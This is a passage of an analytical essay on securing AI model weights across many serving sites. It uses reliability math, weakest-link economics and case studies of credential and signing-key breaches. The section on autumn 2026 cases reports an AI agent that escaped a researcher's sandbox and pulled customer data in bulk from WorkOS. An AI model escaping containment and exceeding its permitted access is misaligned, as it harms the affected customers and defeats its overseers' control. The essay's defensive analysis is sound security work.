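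A central system may be a more tempting target. This is a serious worry for customer records but less so for weights, because any one site already holds the complete model. The center is still the better target for a thief who also wants the company's other models, or next year's.

### Dividing the fleet into cells

Engineers often limit the damage from a bad update or a stolen password by dividing a service into cells, each with its own control plane, accounts and keys. An intruder who takes over one cell then has no automatic way into the others. Suppose a control plane has a 2% chance each year of being taken over by an intruder, and a company replaces its single control plane with four independent ones at the same risk, each managing a quarter of the customers.

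| Yearly outcome | One control plane | Four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Thief gets some customer records | 2% | 7.8% |
| Thief gets all customer records | 2% | 0.000016% |
| Average share of records lost | 2% | 2% |
| Thief gets the weights | 2% | 7.8% |

This is a good exchange for customer records, because the average loss stays the same and the company almost eliminates the risk of a disaster that affects every customer. But it makes weights less safe, because each cell has to hold the whole model to serve it, which gives the company four ways of losing everything instead of one.

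The 7.8% is close to the worst case, though, because it assumes that the four control planes have nothing in common. A company would almost certainly run the same software in all of them. If nine-tenths of each control plane's 2% comes from flaws in that software, the total with four cells is only 2.6%. The cells then add little risk, but they also don't protect against the shared flaws, which account for most of it.

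The calculation also assumes that a small control plane is as easy to break into as a big one. If most of the danger comes from administrators, and each cell has a quarter as many, the risk of each cell might fall to 0.5%, bringing the total back to 2%. Splitting the control plane in four therefore reduces the risk to weights only if each part is more than four times as safe as the original. It's hard to see why that would happen unless the company also changed something else, such as who has access or what software each cell runs.

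### Several kinds of chips and software

A company might instead run its model on several kinds of chips, with different drivers and serving programs, so that no single flaw reaches every site. Critics of software monoculture have long recommended this remedy. The debate began in 2003, when Daniel Geer and six other security specialists warned in a position paper that dependence on Microsoft's products left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Geer (2003) defended the idea in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, where he compared software to farming. He argued that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse, and that a field with a single crop needs ever more energy and fertilizer to survive.

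Bradner (2004) estimated that an organization running operating systems from ten vendors, with no code in common, would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw. But Bradner thought the point irrelevant in practice, because finding more than three suitable systems would be nearly impossible.

The 10% is the right measure for an organization that wants most of its computers to keep working. It is the wrong measure for weights, since the exposed tenth would contain the whole model. Suppose each kind of chip, with its software, has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that lets someone steal the weights. A company that uses one kind has a 1% risk, and a company that uses three has a 3.0% risk. It has added two shared causes and has not removed the one it started with. (The chance that flaws expose all three kinds in the same year is one in a million, which is excellent for uptime.)

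Bruce Schneier, one of the seven who wrote the position paper, later argued against it on similar grounds. In *Software Monoculture*, he says that a single operating system that experts have locked down is much safer than two that less expert staff have configured, and that a network is mainly as secure as its least secure component. He adds that running two systems costs more and, compared with the diversity found in nature, is little better than running one.

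The most careful treatment came out of a plan by the US Air Force to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. The Air Force asked for advice, and 18 speakers from industry and universities met in October 2007. The report on the meeting, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is a different person from Schneier.)

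Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine was set up. Uniformity helps against these, because experts can prepare one setup with great care, whereas a diverse fleet will almost certainly include a badly configured machine. Technology attacks exploit programmers' errors in the software. Uniformity makes these worse, because the same error is present on every machine. Trust attacks exploit trust relationships between machines on the same network. Diversity makes these easier, because an attacker can look for a machine with a weakness they know how to exploit and move from it to the others.

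The report recommended that the Air Force go ahead. The experts believed that configuration mistakes were the main problem, but nobody gave them data to confirm it. They expected attackers to turn to software errors once the easy mistakes were fixed. AI companies' most dangerous opponents are states with the skill to find such errors, while ordinary criminals may depend on configuration mistakes. A uniform setup therefore protects most against the attackers whom a company at SL3 can already handle.

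The monoculture argument gives little reason to diversify the software that protects model weights. Running the same software everywhere is dangerous because one attack can compromise every machine at once, but a thief of weights needs only one machine. A second product would help only if it were safer than the first and replaced it everywhere, which would create another monoculture. The exception is an attacker who has prepared an attack on one product and cannot reach the sites that run it. But the protection then comes from keeping the attacker away from those sites, and diversifying software is an odd way to do that.

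### Random differences between identical programs

Birman and Schneider (2009) argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* for combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Every machine runs the same program, but a tool rearranges it slightly on each one, for instance by placing data at random addresses in memory. An attack that relies on the exact arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

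The Air Force workshop listed it as a drawback that its defence turns breaches of secrecy into outages, since a military command may need its computers to stay up. For a company worried about weight theft, this is a very good trade, because a crashed server can be restarted.

Randomization makes the number of sites matter again. Without it, a thief with a working attack on the shared software succeeds at the first site they try. Suppose that randomization reduces the chance of success to 1% at each site, that the thief gets one try per site, and that there is a 2% yearly chance of such a thief appearing. The yearly risk is then 0.23% with 12 sites and 0.79% with 50. Both figures are far below the 2% that the company would face without randomization, so it would be foolish to give it up just to stop the risk from growing with the number of sites.

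The 1% is a guess, and a patient attacker might do better. According to the workshop report, the defence is only probabilistic and does not cover programs in some languages, and the data a program leaves after a crash may reveal the random arrangement. If a server restarts automatically with the same arrangement, the attacker could also keep trying until someone noticed the crashes.

### Where separation still helps

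Isolating the machines that hold the weights from all other machines can greatly reduce the risk of theft, while isolating them from one another does little. Suppose a company has 100 machines on one network, four of which hold the weights, and an intruder on any machine can reach all the others. If each machine has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised each year, there is a 9.5% yearly chance that an intruder can reach the weights. If the company isolates the four machines and the isolation holds, the chance falls to 0.4%. Schneider recommends this approach against trust attacks, which means limiting how far machines on the same network rely on one another so that an intruder can't use one compromised machine to reach the rest.

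Cells also help when they hold different models. Under the assumptions above, a company that gives each of its four models its own cell has a 7.8% chance of losing at least one model, but only a 2% chance of losing its best. With a single control plane, it has a 2% chance of losing all four at once. If one model is much more valuable than the others, the company can also keep it in fewer places and spend more on guarding those places.

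Diversity is most useful when a thief has to defeat several protections one after another. Suppose two approval systems must both agree before anyone can copy the weights, and each has a 2% chance of being breached each year. If they are independent, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.04%. If a tenth of each system's risk comes from a common cause that breaches both, the chance rises to 0.23%, nearly six times as high. An engineer should therefore want the two systems to have different software, administrators and keys. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. If both employees log in through the same identity system, an intruder who controls that system can impersonate both.

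## An attacker who chooses: weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models

The formulas for separate and shared failures assume that theft occurs at each site at a fixed rate, as breakdowns do in pumps. But a government that wants one particular model can compare the sites that hold it and attack the easiest. Economists who study shared defences have models for this, and in some of them a new site makes the defender worse off even when it is as secure as the average existing site.

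### Three ways to combine effort

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered goods that a whole community shares, such as a flood wall, when each member decides how much to contribute. Economists had traditionally assumed that the contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n members, the protection X that they all get is

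- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2002) illustrates the rules with a city under attack. Under total effort, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under weakest-link, the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest point. Under best-shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

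Varian then works out how much effort each member makes. Member i gains vᵢ if the system holds, bears a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort, and chooses xᵢ to maximize P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the chance that the system holds. Under total effort, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free-ride, because the total already exceeds what they would have chosen. Best-shot gives the same result. Under weakest-link, nobody gains by making more effort than the least careful member, so protection depends on the member with the lowest ratio. Protection can also settle below the level that member would prefer, because no one gains by improving alone.

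According to Hirshleifer, voluntary effort falls short of the ideal least under weakest-link, more under total effort, and most under best-shot. The smaller shortfall under weakest-link is only limited reassurance, because the ideal is also lower. Varian shows that even a perfectly coordinated group should accept a lower chance of success under weakest-link than under total effort, because each improvement requires more effort from every member, not just from the one who can make it most easily.

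### Which rule fits which part of a fleet

The sites of a fleet form a weakest-link system, because each one holds the whole model and a thief needs only one.

Central monitoring is closer to the total-effort model, because every operator that forwards its logs and every analyst who reads them raises the chance of noticing a theft. Varian's result implies that the developer will do nearly all of this work, since it has the most to lose. But a site that sends no logs goes unwatched however hard everyone else works, so the weakest-link model partly applies too.

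Successive barriers inside one site resemble the best-shot model, because a thief who has to get past a guard, a locked cage and a limit on outgoing data will fail if any one of them holds. In *Are Security Experts Useful?*, Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues apply the best-shot rule to anonymity networks that stay secure as long as one node remains uncompromised, and the weakest-link rule to a network that intruders can enter through any of its gateways.

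The models can also be mixed. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is total effort if every weight is one, and weakest-link if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. A fleet falls between the two if the attacker often, but not always, finds the worst site.

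### The weakest target

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) added a game in which the attacker attacks only the player with the lowest protection. The attack always succeeds in one version, while in the other its chance of success depends on how well the target has protected itself.

Each player in this game wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. When the attack always succeeds, no set of choices is stable, because the least protected player can always gain by becoming slightly better protected than the next. The players therefore vary their choices unpredictably, and under almost all conditions they spend more in total than is best for the group. The group would do better to leave one player undefended as a target, preferably a decoy computer (a honeypot) with nothing valuable on it.

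An operator that hosts model weights but cares only about thefts from its own buildings is in the weakest-target game, and can relax once it is a little more secure than its worst competitor. The developer is in the weakest-link game, because it loses the model whichever building the thief chooses. It gains nothing when a good operator improves its security unless the worst operator improves too or the attacker can't tell which is less secure.

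A developer could set up a honeypot, an easily breached site that serves a worthless model. This might waste a thief's time and reveal their methods, but a thief who tests the stolen file will soon find out and can move on to a real site. The decoy helps mainly if the developer notices the break-in and acts on the warning.

### Why more sites hurt when average quality stays the same

Let the cost of breaking into a site be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each site independent of the others. The chance that one site costs more than x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n do is (1 − x)^n. The expected cost of the cheapest site is the integral of this from 0 to 1, which is

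1/(n + 1)

The average difficulty of breaching a site is 0.5 however many sites there are. The easiest site has a difficulty of 0.2 on average when there are four sites and 0.05 when there are 19. Each new site may be the least secure so far, and a very secure new site doesn't make up for an insecure old one.

The table shows how often an attacker with a budget of 0.05 succeeds. All the values are illustrative, since nobody has published what it costs to break into the sites that hold frontier models.

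| Sites | Average cost of a site | Expected cost of the cheapest | Success if the attacker finds the cheapest | Success if the attacker picks one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 19% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 46% | 5% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 62% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 92% | 5% |

The fourth column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^n. This is the formula for independent thefts, with the own-site risk replaced by the share of sites that the attacker has the resources to breach. An attacker who chooses well benefits from every site's chance of being weak, while a random attacker would need a separate attempt on each site.

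An attacker who cannot see which site is weakest, and gets one try, does no better than one who picks at random. If the attacker can inspect k sites before choosing, the expected cost is 1/(k + 1), so the developer could go from 19 sites to 50 without helping an attacker who has time to study only four. Hiding the differences between sites therefore protects a large fleet more than a small one. This protection is fragile because an attacker can try every site in turn if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed.

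### The spread matters more than the number

The fall from 0.2 to 0.05 assumes that a site can cost almost nothing to break into. Suppose the developer enforces a minimum standard, so that costs range from 0.4 to 1. The cheapest site then costs 0.52 on average with four sites and 0.43 with 19, and an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can't break into any of them. Even without a minimum, the fall is slower if very weak sites are rare. If the chance that a site costs less than x is x² instead of x, the cheapest site costs 0.41 on average with four sites and 0.20 with 19.

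Varian finds the same pattern using economics. Adding identical members to a weakest-link system leaves its reliability unchanged. But if members' security costs differ, a larger group is likely to include someone with higher costs than any earlier member, which lowers reliability. Anthropic's providers fit the second case because their security maturity is uneven.

A minimum standard of security costs more to maintain across many sites. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, model a defender who tries to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible, against an attacker who adapts. They assume that the attacker's cost rises linearly with defence spending. If three sites cost $2 million, $5 million and $9 million to break into, and each dollar of defence adds a dollar to the attacker's cost, the first $3 million should all go to the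 weakest site, which raises the minimum to $5 million. The next $8 million should be split equally between the two weakest sites, which raises the minimum to $9 million. After that, raising the minimum by another $1 million costs the defender $3 million, because all three sites need the increase. With 50 equal sites, it would cost $50 million.

Azaiez and Bier concede that the approach does not suit every threat. Some computer attacks cost the attacker almost nothing, and a defender who keeps raising that cost may spend far more than is needed to stop any real attacker. Raising the attacker's costs seems a reasonable objective against a state with a large budget, but a developer would also want to know how likely an attack is to succeed.

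The rising cost also weakens Varian's reassuring result about identical members. In his model, each new member gains its own benefit from a secure system, which justifies its own effort. A developer that opens another site earns more revenue, but it still has the same model to lose. If that loss is a fixed amount V and each of n sites costs c per unit of effort, the best level of effort x at each site satisfies P′(x) = nc/V, where P′(x) is the extra chance of success from a little more effort. Extra effort has diminishing returns, so the best x falls as n grows. A developer that weighs only costs and benefits would therefore protect each site less as it adds sites, unless revenue from the new sites makes the model more valuable.

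Varian's short section on adversaries supports the same conclusion. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what the defender could lose or the attacker could gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to do everything it can and the attack continues. In a weakest-link fleet, each added site raises the defender's cost but not the attacker's, so a developer with a fivefold advantage at one site would lose it at about five sites. This calculation extends a very simple model, and the fivefold figure has no empirical basis, but a developer can't assume that security strong enough to deter spies at one building will remain affordable at 50.

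### Interdependent security

Operators also affect one another's decisions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still load a bomb from another airline's connecting flight, as happened in 1988 when a bomb in a bag checked in Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one disaster is as bad as several, which suits the theft of weights.

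In their numerical example, a firm that does not invest has a 20% chance of a disaster that starts with itself, and a 10% chance of passing one on to the other firm. A disaster costs 1,000 and protection costs 185. The expected cost to a firm is

| | Other firm invests | Other firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 185 | 285 |
| Firm does not invest | 200 | 280 |

Investing is cheaper for a firm only if the other firm also invests. Otherwise, it pays for protection and is still exposed to its neighbour. Both firms would prefer to invest and pay 185 each, but they can get stuck at 280 each, with neither investing. Anything that persuades one to invest will also persuade the other.

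The problem is much worse in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the rest. With d for the chance of a disaster that starts at home, t for the chance that each unprotected neighbour passes one on, and L for the loss, a firm that expects nobody else to invest will pay at most

dL(1 − t)^(n − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 180 for two firms, 63 for 12 and about 1 for 50. As n grows, it approaches zero.

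The effect is probably much smaller for weights. If 11 other sites each have an illustrative own-site risk of 0.2%, there is a 98% chance that none of them loses the weights this year, so a security measure at the twelfth site keeps 98% of its value. The collapse in the example comes from a 10% chance of contagion per neighbour. The effect would matter for weights only if thefts were common or if the attacker could find the weakest site. If the attacker can find that site, improving a better-protected one may have no value.

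### Who pays when an operator loses another firm's model

A more serious problem is that the operator who could prevent a theft may lose little from it. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model lose their own aircraft, but a cloud company that hosts another firm's weights loses a customer and some reputation, and pays whatever damages its contract specifies.

As an illustration, suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and the operator $200 million, and some measure would cut a site's yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. The measure is worth $10 million a year to the developer and $200,000 to the operator. If it costs $1 million, the operator won't buy it. Neither figure includes the harm a thief might do to other people with the model, so the developer may also spend too little.

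The obvious remedies are to have the developer pay or to make the operator liable. Kunreuther and Heal find that liability works in theory but is expensive in practice, because it requires establishing who caused the loss. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. Identical copies of a model would make this harder, because investigators could not tell from the stolen file alone which site it came from.

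Varian adds that under weakest-link, making one party compensate the other after any failure is generally not enough, because both need to be careful and the party that expects compensation has less reason to be. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it fell below a set standard of care, does work. Because an AI developer's own software can also be the cause of a theft, this favours contracts with detailed security requirements over contracts that only provide for a large payment after a theft.

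Inspections can help enforce such a standard. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline association could refuse connecting bags from airlines that don't screen them. A developer can go further by refusing to send its weights to any operator that fails an inspection. This is harder when computing capacity is scarce, which is also when the developer is most likely to accept a weak site.

### Whether the chain is a good picture

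Hoepman objects in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that properly designed secure systems are not chains, because an attacker has to get past more than one defense. A burglar who breaks the worst lock in a house still has to deal with the alarm, and a company has a firewall, software that looks for intruders and antivirus programs on each computer. Hoepman compares security to a wall that people shoot at. One hole is sometimes big enough to crawl through, but usually the attacker needs several.

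This is right about a single site. If a site has three independent barriers and a thief has a 10% chance of getting past each, the thief has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. The best-shot rule understates the benefit of having three barriers because it counts only the strongest, which would leave the thief a 10% chance.

The number of sites still matters, because the chances of getting past each layer multiply within a site, but the risks add up across sites. Twelve such sites have a total risk of about 1.2% if thieves make one attempt on each, and 120 have about 11%. A good fourth barrier at every site would offset that tenfold increase, bringing the risk back to 1.2%, and may be worth adding. But if one site in a fleet of 12 had only one barrier, it would account for nearly all the fleet's risk.

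Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion when both sides decide where to spend. Components are in series if the failure of any one brings down the system, and in parallel if all must fail. In a series system the attacker has the advantage because it can switch to any component, while the defender must guard them all. In a parallel system these roles are reversed. A fleet is a series of sites, each with barriers in parallel. Hausken finds that with enough parallel components the defender does as well as possible, for any finite number of subsystems in series.

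The result describes an extreme case with infinitely many barriers that fail independently. Real sites have a handful, and one stolen administrator account may open several of them. Some of Hoepman's examples also depend on being able to recover after a breach. A payment system can blacklist a cloned card after a few fraudulent purchases to limit the damage, but a developer cannot blacklist a stolen copy of its weights. Logs and alarms count as barriers only if someone reacts before the thief finishes copying.

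### When another guard makes things worse

Every added barrier has helped so far, but Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear facilities could increase the risk. The United States had hurried to do this after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The extra guards might include someone who works for the terrorists, and guards might each do less because they expect the others to act. A stronger guard force might also encourage managers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

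An extract from Sagan in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* uses aircraft engines to explain the first danger. A spare engine keeps a plane flying when another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If, for illustration, each engine has a 1% chance of failing, adding a second engine lowers the chance of a crash from 1.0% to 0.8%, but adding a third raises it to 1.2%.

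Bodyguards have posed the same danger. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the failure to remove Sikh guards from Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security unit in 1984, after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Two of them killed her that October.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects exist but notes that there are no public data on their strength. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is about 84% effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn instead lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value for each guard added, so the force reaches about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn's version is more believable, because many facilities employ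 large guard forces, and experienced managers would be unlikely to do so if a sixth guard made the other five useless.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) derives shirking from incentives instead of assuming it. In its model, several people watch for the same error, all of them suffer if nobody catches it, and each chooses how carefully to look. Adding a watcher always makes the others less careful. The extra watcher still helps if people get most of the benefit of slacking from a little of it and stop there, but can do harm if they keep gaining by slacking further. This harm could happen in a fleet where the developer and three operators all receive the same alerts and each expects another to investigate.

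Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Infiltrators made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. Overconfidence alone did not make it backfire. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that the guard force can grow while the capacity to supervise it stays fixed. An organization that expanded both might avoid the problem.

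Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thinks that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. It may be more relevant to the security of model weights. Bunn argues that one traitor among 20 guards would hardly affect a gunfight with three attackers, whereas one among five might decide it. But a traitor who wants to copy a file does not have to win a gunfight, and the 19 honest guards help prevent the theft only if they are watching. Bunn also points out that a larger force has enough people to require two for every critical task, which applies better to weights.

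The harm from a new protection also depends on what it can access. A guard who can stop visitors at the gate but cannot enter the server hall adds very little new risk. If a security program runs with full privileges on every server, however, anyone who takes control of it may be able to read the weights at every site.

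## Signing keys and credentials that opened whole cloud fleets

Large companies use a central identity service so that they don't have to update password lists on thousands of servers whenever an employee leaves. An employee or program logs in once and receives a token, a short digital statement of the holder's identity and organization, the services the token is for, and when it expires. Servers across the fleet accept the token in place of a password.

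The identity service signs each token with a private key, called the signing key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to make one, so a server needs only the public key to check a token and doesn't have to contact the identity service. However, a thief who has the private key can make tokens that look genuine to every server that trusts that key.

Adding a server adds another copy of the public key, which is useless to a thief, so a fleet of 10,000 servers can have no more places to steal the private key from than a fleet of ten. But when every server stores the same master password, the shared risk q grows with the fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that each server has an independent 0.01% yearly chance of leaking the password. The yearly chance of a leak is then 1.0% with 100 servers and 9.5% with 1,000.

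A server has to check a token's signature, confirm that it should trust the key for this purpose, and confirm that the token comes from the right organization. In each of the two most far-reaching known failures at Microsoft, one of the last two checks was missing.

### The 2016 Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims were 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, links the group to the Chinese government.

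Microsoft created the stolen signing key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and in 2021 they stopped replacing them at all after the process led to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

A consumer key should not have opened a government department's mail, but Exchange Online accepted business tokens signed with one. Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place at customers' request, and it did not properly update the software that services used to tell them apart. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

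The State Department noticed the thefts on June 15 through an alert its own staff had written, which used a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that log. The first access Microsoft could date was a month earlier, but its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the thefts may have started before then. Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing, which suggests that the cancellation worked.

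Nobody has explained how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It had not found any crash dump that contained the key, and it did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but it has no direct evidence. The group may have taken other keys too.

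This gap makes the case hard to use in a forecast. If an engineer moved a file to the wrong network, Microsoft has probably closed that route by now. But if the group used a weakness that nobody has found, the risk may be as high as it was in 2023.

Microsoft believes the harm stayed limited because the group chose its targets carefully to avoid detection. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, but the group seems to have left them alone. An AI company could not count on such restraint to protect it, because a thief who wants one model needs only one account.

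The number of data centers made no difference to what the key could open. But the size of the service may have mattered indirectly. Replacing a key can break any system that relies on it, and Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because it feared another outage. If a key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that a thief has it after seven years is 6.8%, compared with 0.25% for a key replaced after 90 days. Frequent replacement limits how long each stolen key is useful, but it doesn't make thefts rarer. It protects email well because a spy wants to keep reading it, but it protects weights less well because a thief needs to copy them only once.

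The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the theft was preventable and that other cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft in 2023 may therefore not have been a typical cloud company.

### Flaws found before anyone is known to have used them

In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-Jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the service that manages sign-ins for organizations that use Microsoft's cloud. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that a token from the researcher's own test account could be used to impersonate any user, including the most powerful administrators, in nearly every other organization using Entra ID. The Stack gives the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10.

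Microsoft's services used a special kind of token to act on behalf of users, and an old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which organization they came from, so Mollema did not need a stolen key. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to enter most organizations, but tested the steps only on accounts set up for the purpose.

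Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Central control helped because Microsoft could repair the service for every customer at once. The flaw later received the identifier CVE-2025-55241.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but this offers only some reassurance because nothing logged the creation of these tokens. An intruder could also have read an organization's directory without leaving any trace visible to its owner. Only changes, such as adding an administrator, would normally have left one.

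The likely exceptions were the national clouds, separate versions of Microsoft's services with their own signing keys. Mollema had no access to one, so could not test this. As with cells, separate keys help protect weights mainly if the national cloud holds a different model, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

A case at HashiCorp is harder to classify. The company makes Terraform, which engineers use to set up cloud servers, and Vault, which stores passwords and keys. According to Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, attackers stole credentials that could have let them sign and publish new versions of HashiCorp's software. This could have caused fleet-wide damage, but nobody had found a malicious version.

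An estimate of q should include such openings but give them less than full weight. A flaw that a researcher reports does no harm, but a state might have found it first. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that cloud companies don't always publish the flaws they fix when customers don't need to act, so the public list of openings is certainly incomplete.

### Updates, tokens and backups

Several other cases involved a supplier that many organizations shared. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, Russian state hackers hid a back door in an update to network management software, and thousands of organizations installed it. At some of them, the hackers stole the organization's signing key and used it to forge tokens for its cloud accounts. They went unnoticed for months, until one of the victims, a security company, discovered them. The common-mode failure was the update, since each signing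 key opened the accounts of only one organization. The hackers followed up at only a small share of the organizations they could have entered.

In August 2025, thieves obtained tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat program made by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records, and each connection had its own token. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves systematically exported large volumes of data from at least August 8 to August 18. One of its analysts told CyberScoop that more than 700 organizations might be affected. The tokens opened only the accounts of customers who had connected Drift, but Salesforce's own security, however good, did little to protect those customers.

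In 2025, an intruder accessed the backups of every customer who had used SonicWall's service for storing copies of their firewall settings. Firewalls filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. SonicWall confirmed the full extent of the breach after first giving a smaller estimate. The passwords in the files were still encrypted, but SecurityWeek reports that the company urged affected customers to reset all of them. SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* attributes the breach to a state-sponsored group and says that it affected only the backup files.

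### Cases from the autumn of 2026

In the most relevant recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on October 6, 2026, that criminals were using its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the criminals took billing information and passwords or keys from a "limited number" of customer accounts. Later that month, criminals broke into another cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On October 24, they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program.

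This time, the data included model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026) lists unfinished weights belonging to a few customers and adds that Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports that the breach affected weights. Neither article names the models or gives their size. Because the weights were unfinished, they were probably not the ones Fireworks was serving to users, in which case the number of serving sites would have made no difference.

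The stolen credentials also gave access to other companies' systems. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber, Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor each traced a breach of their own to Fireworks. At Uber, the intruder used valid credentials to read driver's license data without setting off Uber's alerts. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agent's work. Those records contained further credentials, which someone used to plant a tampered software extension. Every outside company that holds a powerful credential is another place it can be stolen from, so the shared risk can grow with the number of suppliers even if the number of sites stays the same.

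A breach at Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications, may have had a much wider reach. On October 30 Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all their environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. Customers had already seen strangers using their AI accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026), engineers applied a first patch 19 minutes after an outside alert. Northflank had not disclosed how the intruders got in or how many customers they affected.

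Encryption may have held at SonicWall and failed at Northflank because a backup service can store a password without reading it, while a hosting platform has to decrypt its customers' settings to run their programs. A server that runs an AI model is like a hosting platform in this respect, since it needs the unencrypted weights.

A breach of a central service can expose a small share of its users or all of them. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the AI keys of 1.4% of OpenCode users may have leaked. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that an AI-driven attack on Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, exposed scrambled passwords and working tokens for all its users.

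WorkOS provides sign-in services to other companies, so a breach there could have been very serious, but the intruder reached only an internal sales tool and its customer records. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first access to October 25, and WorkOS noticed five days later when the agent retrieved records in bulk. A thief stealing model weights would also have to copy data in bulk and would risk being detected the same way.

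A company can cancel a key most easily when it controls all the machines that accept it. Keystone, which sells small devices that store cryptocurrency, used a secret key to prove that each device was genuine. After a thief took that key from Keystone's website, counterfeits could pass this check. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). An AI company can replace the keys on its own servers far more cheaply, if it notices the theft in time.

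### The Snowflake thefts: many separate passwords

In 2024, thieves took data from about 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses large databases. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that the security company Mandiant traced the thefts to passwords that malware had collected from computers Snowflake did not own, rather than to a single break-in at Snowflake. Some of the passwords dated back to November 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so customers had left them unchanged for years.

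Snowflake had an obvious interest in this explanation, and Mandiant was helping it investigate. Still, passwords of such different ages suggest many small thefts rather than one break-in.

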